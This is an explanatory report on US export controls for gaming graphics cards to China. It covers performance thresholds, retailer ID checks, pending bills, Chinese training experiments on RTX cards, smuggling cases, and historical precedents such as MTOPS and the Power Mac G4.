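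Staying below 12 million TPP does not guarantee that an export is legal either. BIS used the rule's introduction to interpret an older control on chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says this control has always covered data centres of any size that provide more than 50 per cent of their computing power to such a company. If a small centre in Vietnam has 100 RTX 5090s and rents 60 of them to a Chinese company, that company uses only 3 per cent of the new limit, but by BIS's reading the cards were exported for it and needed permission. BIS advises anyone who got this wrong to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable", which is fair because Chinese companies had openly rented chips abroad for years.

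Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to these companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose. Public comments are due by 19 January, and BIS could clarify the term and the counting rules in response, but probably not before many operators have to decide what to do.

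### A declaration at the shop counter

Some American buyers now have to promise that their gaming card will stay in the country. At the start of October 2026, a Reddit user described buying a ready-made PC with an RTX 5090 from Micro Center, a US computer store chain. According to TechSpot's account of the post, the store manager scanned the customer's driving licence and asked for a signature on a form. The customer had to either declare that the PC was for personal or business use in the United States or identify the real end user, and also promise that nobody would take it abroad by exporting or reselling it. The manager said the procedure was two days old.

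The account comes from one customer, who included a picture of the form. Two other users claimed that Micro Center had refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had bought one before. Their claims are weaker evidence, and the refusals could just as well have been meant to stop people from reselling scarce cards within the US.

No export rule seems to require the form. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) concludes that it follows federal guidance against diversion but "does not appear federally mandated". A sale in a US shop is not an export, but the export regulations forbid anyone to sell a controlled item knowing that the buyer is about to export it illegally. The form's main value to Micro Center is probably that a signed declaration helps show the shop did not know, and a scanned ID gives investigators a name if the card is later found in Shenzhen.

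The promise goes well beyond the law. It rules out taking the PC to any country for any reason, whereas an American who moves to Germany can generally take an RTX 5090 along without a licence. It is doubtful that Micro Center could enforce the extra restriction. TechSpot asks what would happen if the buyer sold the card years later and the second owner, who never signed the form, sent it abroad. A smuggler could also sign a false declaration. Having to show identification makes that riskier, but a group that recruits a different buyer for each card would still be hard to catch.

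### Bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers in May 2025, would extend the controls on gaming cards by requiring manufacturers to equip exported chips with a way to verify their location. The Act does not mention games, but it defines the chips by reference to 3A090, 4A090 and some related entries, which cover the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 as well as the H100. A buyer in France, who needs no licence today, would get a card that could report which country it was in. This would give BIS better information about diversion than Micro Center's form does, but it would also put a feature for enforcing export controls in cards owned by millions of people who have never dealt with those controls.

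The AI Overwatch Act might go further. Its December 2025 draft used the H20 as the threshold. If only TPP counted, the bill would cover the RTX 5080, which BIS lets Nvidia sell in China without notifying the agency. If a chip also had to match the H20's memory bandwidth, the bill would not cover even the RTX 5090. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in January 2026.

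Neither bill seems to have become law by December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

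## Can gaming cards do the work the controls are meant to prevent?

Gaming cards can fine-tune AI models, run models that fit in their memory and train small models from scratch. Researchers in China have published detailed measurements of such training on up to 96 cards. But training a leading model takes tens of thousands of data-centre chips, and no one seems to have published an attempt to do it on gaming cards.

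### What a gaming card lacks

The table compares two gaming cards with two data-centre chips. The speeds are for training with 16-bit numbers and 32-bit totals, without sparsity.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | A100 (80 GB) | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 2,039 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Link to other cards, both directions | 64 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
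| Trillion operations per second | 165 | 210 | 312 | 990 |
| Rated power | 450 W | 575 W | 400 W | 700 W |
| Trillion operations per second per watt | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 1.41 |

The memory gap between Nvidia's gaming cards and its data-centre chips has been growing. Its best gaming card had 24 gigabytes in 2020 and 32 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, its data-centre chips went from 40 gigabytes on the first A100 to 141 on the H200.

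The H100 does nearly four times as much work per watt as either gaming card. A data centre built on gaming cards therefore needs more electricity and cooling for the same output. It also needs more room, since an ordinary RTX 4090 fills at least three expansion slots and does about a sixth of an H100's work.

Data-centre chips also store extra check bits, which let them detect and repair a memory bit that has flipped by accident. On the RTX 4090 this protection is optional, and using it slows the card somewhat. A flipped bit in a game may mean one wrong pixel for a sixtieth of a second, but in a training run it can corrupt a weight that thousands of later steps build on.

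Another obstacle is Nvidia's licence for the driver, the software through which a computer controls the card. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), points out that the licence prohibits using gaming cards in data centres. A company that ignores the ban may have trouble getting support or warranty repairs, but the ban is part of a private contract, so breaking it is not an export offence.

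### Fitting a model with 70 billion parameters

At 16 bits, each weight takes up two bytes, so 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes.

- With 24-gigabyte cards: 140 ÷ 24 = 5.8, so six cards
- With 80-gigabyte cards: 140 ÷ 80 = 1.75, so two cards

Six gaming cards would have only 4 gigabytes to spare, compared with 20 for the two larger cards. Each conversation also takes up memory, so an operator would probably want seven or eight gaming cards. Three of the RTX 4090s that Chinese workshops have converted to 48 gigabytes would be enough for the weights. The operator could also compress the weights to 4 bits each, usually with some loss of quality, and fit them on two unmodified cards.

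Training takes much more memory. In a common set-up, each weight needs about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the adjustment calculated during training) and twelve for a more precise copy and a record of past adjustments. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, which would take 47 gaming cards or 14 of the larger ones to hold. These counts don't include memory for the intermediate results that each card must keep while it works through a batch.

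### Moving 14 gigabytes of gradients

If several cards each train a copy of a model on different text, they have to combine their gradients after every batch. A model with 7 billion weights has 14 gigabytes of gradients at 16 bits. RTX 4090s exchange gradients through the computer's ordinary expansion slots, known as PCIe. A100s use NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips. The RTX 3090 had an NVLink connector too, but Nvidia left it off the RTX 4090.

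The speeds in the table add up both directions, so the time to send the gradients one way depends on half of each:

- PCIe, at 32 gigabytes per second: 14 ÷ 32 = 0.44 seconds
- NVLink on an A100, at 300 gigabytes per second: 14 ÷ 300 = 0.05 seconds

The usual method of combining gradients requires each card to send almost twice this amount, which almost doubles both times but leaves NVLink about nine times as fast. If the cards spend three seconds computing each batch, a wait of almost a second adds almost a third to the time per batch, while a tenth of a second adds about 3 percent. Engineers can reduce the delay by sending some gradients while the cards are still computing, or by dividing the model among the cards so that each has fewer gradients to send.

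### What IAPS expected

IAPS asked how much AI computing power China could accumulate by buying gaming cards. It probably wrote the study in 2024, since it supports BIS's budget request for fiscal year 2025 and treats GPT-5 as a future model. IAPS reviewed the technical literature, interviewed experts in distributed computing and simulated three scenarios up to 2035:

- **Baseline:** Chinese buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking largely worked and policy on gaming cards stayed the same.
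- **Massive investment:** Buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because BIS would respond, and used it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement:** Buyers have less access to legal imports and turn partly to smuggling.

IAPS estimated that a well-resourced effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to roughly a third. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035.

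IAPS concluded that China could use such a stockpile to quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Within five years, China could use it to train a model with as much computing power as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, but that would not be enough to keep pace with the leading developers. The stockpile would provide at most a fifth of the computing power IAPS forecast from China's own AI chips, so China would have little reason to rely on gaming cards for long if its chip factories did well.

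IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because it knew of no technical definition that manufacturers could not design around. It also advised BIS to monitor where the cards went, and to refuse to let exporters use the licence exception for listed companies or for any future gaming card highly suitable for large AI workloads. IAPS wanted Congress to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $223 million, and Nvidia and its competitors to withdraw warranties and support from gaming cards used in data centres. BIS may already have been stricter than IAPS advised, since Nvidia reported in early 2024 that the exception had not led to any approvals for customers in China.

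Newer hardware figures mostly weaken the case for buying gaming cards. The RTX 5090 launched at 1,999 dollars, about 7 per cent of the 27,000 dollars reported for an H200 in China in early 2026. At those prices, the RTX 5090 does almost three times as much 16-bit training arithmetic per dollar as the H200. But by October 2026 it usually cost more than 7,000 dollars in the United States, and at that price the H200 does about a fifth more per dollar. The comparison is rough because the two cards' prices come from different countries and months. The speed gap has also widened sooner than IAPS expected. Nvidia's B200 has 5.4 times the RTX 5090's TPP, which already exceeds the fivefold difference IAPS forecast for 2035, although TPP measures peak speed and IAPS was estimating training speed.

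### Sixty-four RTX 4090s against 32 A100s

IAPS thought that engineers could overcome most of the practical problems with enough effort. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models, tested this on RTX 4090s in *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared eight servers with eight 4090s each to four servers with eight A100s each. The A100s were linked by NVLink and by a network eight times as fast as the 4090s' network.

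Sun and colleagues divided each model into stages, so that one card held the first few layers and passed its results to the card with the next few. This needs much less communication than sharing the work of every layer. But cards late in the chain are idle at the start of a batch, and early ones have to store many intermediate results until the corrections come back. To reduce both problems, they cut each piece of text into slices and scheduled the slices separately, so later cards could start sooner and early cards had less to store. They calculated that, for a model with 13 billion parameters, four slices cut the peak memory for intermediate results by more than 70 per cent.

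The models were versions of Meta's Llama 2 with two layers removed. The times are for one training step.

| Model | 64 RTX 4090s | 32 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.17 seconds | 3.22 seconds |
| 13 billion | 5.85 seconds | 6.13 seconds |
| 34 billion | 17.04 seconds | 16.17 seconds |

Two gaming cards therefore did about as much work as one A100. Sun and colleagues put the price of a server at $30,000 with RTX 4090s and $150,000 with A100s. Eight RTX 4090 servers cost $240,000 and four A100 servers cost $600,000, so the gaming cards did about 2.5 times as much work per dollar.

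It took two gaming cards to match one A100 mainly because Nvidia had halved the gaming cards' speed when they keep totals in 32 bits. On the 13-billion-parameter model, each RTX 4090 did 116 trillion operations per second, or 70 per cent of its peak in this mode, while the A100s reached 71 per cent of theirs. With this scheduling, the gaming cards lost almost nothing to their slower connections. On the largest model, they fell to 61 per cent and the A100s only to 69, which suggests that memory and communication start to matter as models grow.

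Sun and colleagues tested speed and did not train a finished model. Each run lasted 100 steps, and they averaged the last ten. To imitate clusters of up to 2,048 chips, they reduced the amount of text per step so that each card had about as much work as it would in the larger cluster. This reproduces the idle time but not the network traffic or breakdowns of 2,048 real cards. They estimated that a cluster of a thousand RTX 4090s would lose less than 5 per cent of its time to failures. But they based that estimate on the failure rate of A100s, and gaming cards running day and night may well fail more often.

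The gaming cards also used more than twice as much power for the same work. Sun and colleagues calculated that, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the A100s' electricity savings would take about 24 years to make up for their higher price. A laboratory with a limited budget could easily accept the gaming cards' higher power use. But for a data centre that cannot get a larger power connection, the price of electricity matters less than how much computing it can do with the power it has.

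### A small model trained from scratch

A Tsinghua team that included two of the same researchers did train a complete language model on RTX 5090s (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Puro-2B*). The model has 2 billion parameters, and they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens in 17.6 days, starting with 24 cards and continuing with 96. The final run cost less than $6,900 at their assumed rental price of about 31 cents per card per hour. That figure excludes the experiments they needed to find the method.

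On Luo and colleagues' set of 15 tests in mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge, the resulting model scored close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024. The cards only partly explain the low cost. Luo and colleagues also did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, chose their data carefully and used a more efficient method of adjusting the weights. They estimated that the RTX 5090 provides about 2.7 times as much computing power per dollar as the H200, which fits the card's launch price better than the price American shops charged two months later.

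The model's small size also helps explain why the cards did well. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 2-billion-parameter model takes about 32 gigabytes, which is all the memory on one RTX 5090. Such a model is easy to divide among a few cards, and its gradients take up only 4 gigabytes.

### Fine-tuning on one server

Fine-tuning usually needs far less text than the original training, so a developer can accept a slower machine. *RoundPipe*, a system for fine-tuning on gaming cards, can handle larger models than those in the Tsinghua experiments. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) describes tests on a single server with eight RTX 4090s and 800 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

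The server could adjust every weight of a model with 32 billion parameters. It could also fine-tune Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, using LoRA, a less demanding technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices alongside them. At 16 bits, the original weights take up 470 gigabytes, more than twice the 192 gigabytes of memory on the eight cards, so the server has to keep most of them in its ordinary memory until a card uses them. RoundPipe ran 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as earlier methods on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

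For the controls, starting from an existing model may matter more than training a small one from scratch. Many good models are free to download, including Chinese ones with hundreds of billions of parameters. Someone who wants a model for a military or surveillance task can start with one of these, and the expensive part of the training has already been done on other chips.

### Answering users

The speed of running a model for one user depends mostly on memory bandwidth, as it does on the H20. A model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on any card in the table. Dividing a card's bandwidth in gigabytes per second by 16 gives its maximum speed in tokens per second, which is 63 for an RTX 4090, 112 for an RTX 5090 and 209 for an H100. Real speeds are lower, but even 21 tokens per second, a third of the RTX 4090's maximum, is faster than most people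 read.

Serving many users is harder on a gaming card. After loading this model, the RTX 4090 has 8 gigabytes of memory left for conversations and the H100 has 64, so the H100 can hold about eight times as many. An operator can serve more users by buying more gaming cards, since each one can run its own copy of the model without communicating with the others.

A larger model needs several cards, but slow links between them are less of a problem than in training. If six RTX 4090s each hold a sixth of a 70-billion-parameter model's layers, each card passes only about 16 kilobytes to the next for each token. That transfer takes less than a millionth of a second over a PCIe slot, plus a short delay to start. The cards have to take turns, so reading all 140 gigabytes of the model takes 0.14 seconds at the speed of one card, and a single user gets at most seven tokens per second. Two H100s taking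 turns could produce 24. With several users, the operator can keep all six cards busy by having each work on a different user's answer.

These figures are calculated from data sheets, so they show what is possible rather than how well a particular program would run. They still leave little doubt that gaming cards are useful for running small and medium-sized models, which is why some of the RTX 4090s in China ended up in servers.

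### How far this is from a leading model

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 200 times as much arithmetic as training Puro-2B. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 H800s. If RTX 5090s could maintain the speed they reached on Puro-2B, about 3,100 of them could do the same training in two months. The cards would cost about $22 million at October 2026 prices.

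The cards almost certainly could not sustain that speed. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so training it at 16 bytes per parameter would mean spreading a single copy over at least 336 cards, whereas Puro-2B nearly fits on one. Different tokens use different parts of the model, so the cards would constantly have to send data to each other. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to fit this traffic onto the H800's links, which are about three times as fast as an RTX 5090's slot. At a quarter of the speed, the job would take more than 12,000 cards. That would be difficult and wasteful, but a wealthy company could probably do it.

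Leading models have become more expensive to train since DeepSeek-V3 came out in 2024. To match the arithmetic of 30,000 H100s, a developer would need about 140,000 RTX 5090s, even if the links between cards didn't slow them down. The cards alone would draw about 81 megawatts, compared with 21 for the H100s. IAPS was right that gaming cards could produce significant AI systems but not keep up with the leaders. Its estimate of the speed gap now looks too low, but later experiments support its view that engineers can solve the practical problems, at least with up to a few dozen cards.

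### Who uses gaming cards for AI in China

The Tsinghua papers are the firmest evidence, because the researchers describe their own machines. Zhipu AI sponsored the computing for the RTX 4090 experiments. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, two months before the paper came out. The cards may well have arrived legally, though, because Nvidia could sell the RTX 4090 in China without permission until November 2023. Yanfu Investments provided some of the cards for the RTX 5090 experiments.

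The second cluster reportedly used RTX 5090s, which have needed permission for export to China since their launch. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules, because the cards could have been in another country, or the researchers could have used the name loosely for the Chinese RTX 5090D. But Luo and colleagues say that policy as well as cost kept them from using GB200s, Nvidia's newer data-centre chips. The controls on data-centre chips therefore seem to have pushed at least one Chinese laboratory towards gaming cards.

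Evidence about the wider market is weaker and gives no reliable count of the cards involved. IAPS cites news reports of workshops rebuilding gaming cards for AI and of Chinese resellers stockpiling them. It concludes that Chinese users are likely running small or moderate AI workloads on these cards.

At least some RTX 4090s were part of an alleged smuggling operation. In August 2025, the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* announced charges against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company. Prosecutors alleged that they exported AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars without a licence, using companies in other countries to hide the destination. Court documents cited in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* list H100s and RTX 4090s in a December 2024 shipment. Freifeld,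 reporting for Reuters, adds that ALX had bought more than 200 H100s from the server maker Super Micro, and that the gaming cards were PNY-branded.

The charges concern how the cards left the United States and do not establish what the buyers wanted them for. Shipping them with H100s makes AI use more likely, but a dealer could also have been supplying gamers willing to pay a high price. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in a Los Angeles federal court in January 2026 to conspiring to export AI chips. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of a year and a day in a California federal court that June. Both descriptions fit the ALX case but could concern another one.

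Larger cases have involved data-centre chips. At the end of September 2026, federal prosecutors charged the owner of another Californian company with smuggling more than $300 million worth of hardware, including servers with A100s and H100s (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). He has not been convicted. One order in the indictment was for 27 servers with H100s. If each server held eight chips, matching their 16-bit training arithmetic would take almost 1,300 RTX 4090s, so a smuggler who can get H100s has little reason to bother with gaming cards.

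### Should the controls cover gaming cards?

The main argument for controlling gaming cards is that they are cheap and plentiful. Two RTX 4090s did the work of an A100 for two fifths of the price, and Nvidia makes gaming cards in very large numbers. If BIS restricted only data-centre chips, a Chinese developer could buy tens of thousands of gaming cards openly, without using smugglers or foreign data centres. The cards are good at running and fine-tuning models, and BIS has said since January 2025 that it is concerned about China's deployment of AI as well as its training. A ceiling on gaming cards' performance also discourages Nvidia from making one with more memory and faster links to win back Chinese AI customers.

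IAPS's forecast suggests that even a determined stockpiler of gaming cards would gain at most about a fifth of the computing power China could expect from its own chips, and would have to run a huge, inefficient cluster to use it. This is a good reason to think gaming cards matter little, but it is weaker if Chinese factories fall behind the forecast, because the same number of gaming cards would then make up a larger share of the total. The argument also assumes that total computing power is what matters, which would not be true for a military office that wants to run one model on a few servers.

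Opponents of controls can answer that the controls cannot stop a buyer like this military office. It could use RTX 4090s bought before November 2023, or the RTX 4090D, which is only slightly slower. For a small model, several slower cards would do. The restriction hurts gamers and shops, while a laboratory can buy a few more cards. On this view, the controls prevent almost none of the AI work that gaming cards do well, and might prevent only the training of leading models, which gaming cards do badly.

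Supporters could reply that the controls don't have to stop every use to be worthwhile. Replacing 100 cards is easy, but replacing 100,000 takes a lot of money, power and engineering time. That argument works for the data-centre controls, but it works for gaming cards only if the permitted versions are much worse for AI, and the RTX 4090D was not. The RTX 5090D V2 comes closer, because Nvidia cut its memory to 24 gigabytes as well as its speed. Even so, a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs six of those cards instead of five RTX 5090s, which is inconvenient for a laboratory but probably wouldn't stop it.

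## How well can a performance number mark the boundary of a rule?

A performance number works well as a boundary only if it rises and falls with the danger officials have in mind. TPP is a fairly good guide to how useful a chip is for training large models, but a poor guide to how useful it is for running them. US officials had similar trouble in the 1990s, when they controlled computer exports by theoretical operations per second and had to keep raising the limit.

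### Four ways a limit can fail

A performance limit covers harmless products if they score as high as dangerous ones. Most people who buy an RTX 4090 want to play games on it, but the card has been in the upper tier of 3A090 since November 2023.

A performance limit misses dangerous chips whose strengths it doesn't measure. The H20 has high memory bandwidth, but it needed no licence under 3A090 because neither TPP nor performance density measures bandwidth.

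Manufacturers also design products to fall just below a limit, as Nvidia did when it cut the speed of the A100's link to other chips by a third and sold the result as the A800. A limit still works if manufacturers can get under it only by making a chip much worse for AI, but it fails when the chip's score falls by more than its usefulness does.

A fixed limit also becomes outdated as hardware improves. The second-fastest gaming card in the RTX 30 series had 47 per cent of the permitted TPP, while its counterpart in the RTX 50 series had 75 per cent, even though people still buy such cards for games. A limit can become outdated even if chips stay the same, because developers may start to need different capabilities from them. For example, memory bandwidth became more important once models began to write long chains of reasoning before answering.

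If a rule uses a single performance number, lowering the limit misses fewer dangerous chips but covers more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. A second measurement can reduce both problems if it helps separate dangerous chips from harmless ones. BIS wanted performance density and the data-centre test to do this.

### What the 2023 rule improved and what it moved

The 2023 rule left much less computing power uncontrolled than the 2022 rule. The fastest chip Nvidia could sell to China without a licence went from the H800, with a TPP of about 15,800, to the H20, with 2,368, an 85 per cent cut in the arithmetic speed that training needs most. But the H20's memory was at least as fast as the H800's, so the new rule restricted training models much more than running them. BIS was mainly worried about training in 2023, and by that standard the rule was a clear improvement.

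The new rule also made it more expensive to design a chip that complied. Nvidia could turn an A100 into an A800 without wasting any silicon, but it built the H20 on a die far larger than the chip's computing power required. But the new rule also has more limits to design around, and Nvidia soon had products just below four of them: the RTX 4090D, the H20, the L20 and the L2.

As a tradeoff, BIS covered a larger number of harmless products. The 2022 test covered no gaming cards, but the 2023 rule covered the RTX 4090 and, probably by accident, some of Intel's server processors. The note for non-data-centre chips kept the problem small by exempting slower gaming cards.

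BIS did least about its thresholds going out of date. CSET wrote after the 2023 rule that the Biden administration expected the rule to need yearly updates, but the TPP ceiling for gaming cards is still 4,800 three years later. The density limits can become outdated even faster, because a better manufacturing process raises the density of small chips as well as large ones, as happened with the L4.

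### Computers rated in MTOPS

In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Like TPP, the rating was calculated from a machine's design rather than measured in a test, and operations on longer numbers counted for more. A computer with several processors scored nearly the sum of their ratings. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists one Intel server processor at 1,283 MTOPS and a machine with eight of them at 8,983.

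From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, and could send almost nothing to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. Most of the argument was over tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

The limits rose quickly. In 1992 exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report by Congress's research service. For civilian buyers in tier 3, the limit was 7,000 in 1996 and 190,000 by March 2002. Officials set at least three of the increases to fit a particular kind of machine that was on sale or soon would be:

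| Announced | New limit (MTOPS) | Machine | Its rating (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Server with eight Intel Pentium III Xeons, due by mid-2000 | 12,251 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Server with eight newer processors, due in early 2001 | 26,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Server with 32 Intel Itaniums | 190,000 |

In 2022 BIS seems to have done the reverse and set its limits low enough to cover an existing chip, the A100. Both times, officials apparently started with a product and chose limits to fit it.

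The tier 3 limit doubled about every 16 months between 1996 and 2002. If BIS had raised its TPP threshold of 4,800 at that pace since October 2022, the threshold would now be above 40,000, and the B200's TPP alone would no longer require Nvidia to get a licence to sell it in China.

President Clinton's 1999 report to Congress conceded that computers of every speed had military uses. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS. The administration raised the export limit anyway because it thought faster computers had become too common to control.

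GAO was not convinced. A 1997 law required the president to assess how foreign military uses of these computers would affect national security, but Clinton's report discussed the health of the US computer industry instead. Neither the law nor the regulations defined "uncontrollable". The Defense Department said companies would make the new servers in the millions, but an industry study the department had used forecast sales of fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines in 2000. GAO also criticized the government's reasons for later limits in *Export Controls* (2002) and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

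GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because buyers could link uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the licence limit was 28,000, and a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had built one. Clusters were harder to run than single machines, and some programs could not be divided among many computers, but a limit on each machine still did little to restrict the total computing power a buyer could assemble. BIS added the density limits for AI chips in 2023 because of the same worry.

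### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on 31 August 1999 and built an advertisement around the export limits. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes the narrator as saying that a personal computer had for the first time been "classified as a weapon by the US government". Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, claimed that the company could not export the G4 to more than 50 countries.

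GAO gives the 400-megahertz model a rating of 2,469 MTOPS. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* gives the 450-megahertz model 2,775. These were the requirements for computers with such ratings when the G4 went on sale:

| Buyer | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Anyone in tier 1 or 2 | No licence |
| Civilian in tier 3 | Notice to the Commerce Department, and a licence only if an agency objected within ten days |
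| Military or weapons organisation in tier 3 | Licence |
| Anyone in tier 4 | Licence, almost always refused |

Jobs's figure probably came from the 50 countries in tier 3, where Apple had to send a notice but could still sell to civilians if no agency objected. The automatic licence requirement for civilian buyers there began at 12,300 MTOPS, about five times the rating of the slower G4. *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), had raised that threshold from 7,000 four weeks before the G4's launch. The G4 stopped needing even a notice in early 2000, when the notice threshold rose from 2,000 to 6,500.

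The G4 was also not legally a weapon. The Commerce Department controls civilian goods that also have military uses, and TechJunkie is right to call Apple's claim misleading. In its advertisement, Apple joked that computers with Intel's Pentium processors were harmless. GAO's table puts the 733-megahertz Pentium III below the notice threshold, at 1,710, but AMD's Athlon, another ordinary PC processor, was above it at 2,130. The story persists in Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*, which describes the G4 as banned from export.

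The RTX 4090 later required much the same kind of notice as the G4, one that agencies could object to, but the results were very different. GAO counted 4,092 computers above 2,000 MTOPS that the government approved for tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 for China. Nvidia reported in early 2024 that the newer notice procedure had produced no approvals for customers in China. The strictness of a limit therefore depends as much on how officials handle the notices as on the number itself.

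### The PlayStation 2

Japan put export controls on a game console in March 2000. Widescreen Review, a home-cinema magazine, reported that the Trade Ministry had classified the PlayStation 2 and its memory card as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons". Japanese newspapers compared the console's fast image processing to that of missile guidance systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Quang Hong, an editor at the games industry site Gamasutra, said the first controls were imposed because of the console's encryption. These accounts don't mention a performance limit that the console exceeded, so the case is better evidence about classifying products by their features than by performance numbers.

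The rule was a poor fit for a mass-market product. According to Hong, Japanese exporters needed a licence for possible military technology worth more than $472, so Sony would have needed one to ship two or more consoles. The control also applied to exports to the United States and Europe, which American computer rules of the time mostly did not restrict.

By 19 April the ministry had simplified the procedure because the console was "after all, a general-purpose product", as the minister, Takashi Fukaya, explained, according to Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000). Officials could make the change within weeks because they had to reconsider only one product. To do the same for the RTX 4090, BIS would have to write an exception or change a limit that also covers other cards.

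Sony said it could not compromise its technology just to escape a government control, according to CDRinfo's *Japan to Ease Sony Playstation2 Export Controls*. Nvidia did compromise its chips for China to escape controls, but it stood to lose its sales of the affected chips in a large market, whereas Sony expected some extra paperwork.

### From MTOPS to adjusted peak performance

By 2000 government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS no longer worked. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out memory access, the connections between processors and other features that affect real performance. Experts meeting in 1997 had already found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

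GAO recommended that the Commerce Department bring experts together to find a better approach. It later reported that an advisory committee had set up a government-industry panel to replace the measure. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on weapons and related technology, adopted a new measure called adjusted peak performance. The United States was using it by June 2006.

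Adjusted peak performance counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers that are at least 64 bits long:

- Adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of operations per second, added up over all processors

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the kind in many traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in "weighted teraflops". This metric suits simulations of weather or nuclear explosions, which often need high-precision numbers, but it leaves out the 8-bit and 16-bit operations that neural networks mostly use.

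The old measure still applies to whole computers, and it caused a brief scare in 2024. Some reports assumed that its limit of 70 weighted teraflops would stop sales of the RTX 4090D and the H20, because their advertised speeds were 73.5 and 74 teraflops. PC Gamer corrected its article, *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)* (2024). The limit applied to systems rather than single chips, and the advertised speeds were not for 64-bit numbers. At 64 bits, each product does only about 1 trillion operations per second, and even a server with eight H20s would score less than 8 weighted teraflops.

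The panel replaced an outdated measure with one that suited the supercomputers of its time. Twenty years later, a server that can run some of the largest language models scores at most about a tenth of the limit. Officials could lower the limit, but that would cover more scientific computers without measuring AI performance any better.

### The case for a number

The best argument for a performance number is that a company can apply it before designing or shipping a product, without having to guess what an official will think. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that supporters of MTOPS valued its stability and the common classification it gave everyone, and thought an imperfect measure was better than none.

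A numerical threshold lets outsiders check whether a rule covers a chip. CSET classified more than 100 chips under the 2023 rule, mostly from published specifications, which it could not have done if the rule relied on confidential judgements. But exporters and journalists still make mistakes, such as confusing sparse and dense speeds, so the rule also needs clear instructions for calculating the number.

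A peak speed calculated from a chip's design is also easier to use in law than a measured speed, because it does not depend on the customer's software. In 2000 the Commerce Department's advisers considered Linpack, a standard test of how fast a computer solves equations. They pointed out that changing the operating system would change the result, and an exporter might not know which system the customer would use.

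The same performance formula applies to every manufacturer, but its effects are less neutral. The Commerce Department's advisers warned that MTOPS would cause the government to treat computers with the same capabilities differently. Performance density has a similar problem, since it penalises a company for using a better manufacturing process.

### The case against

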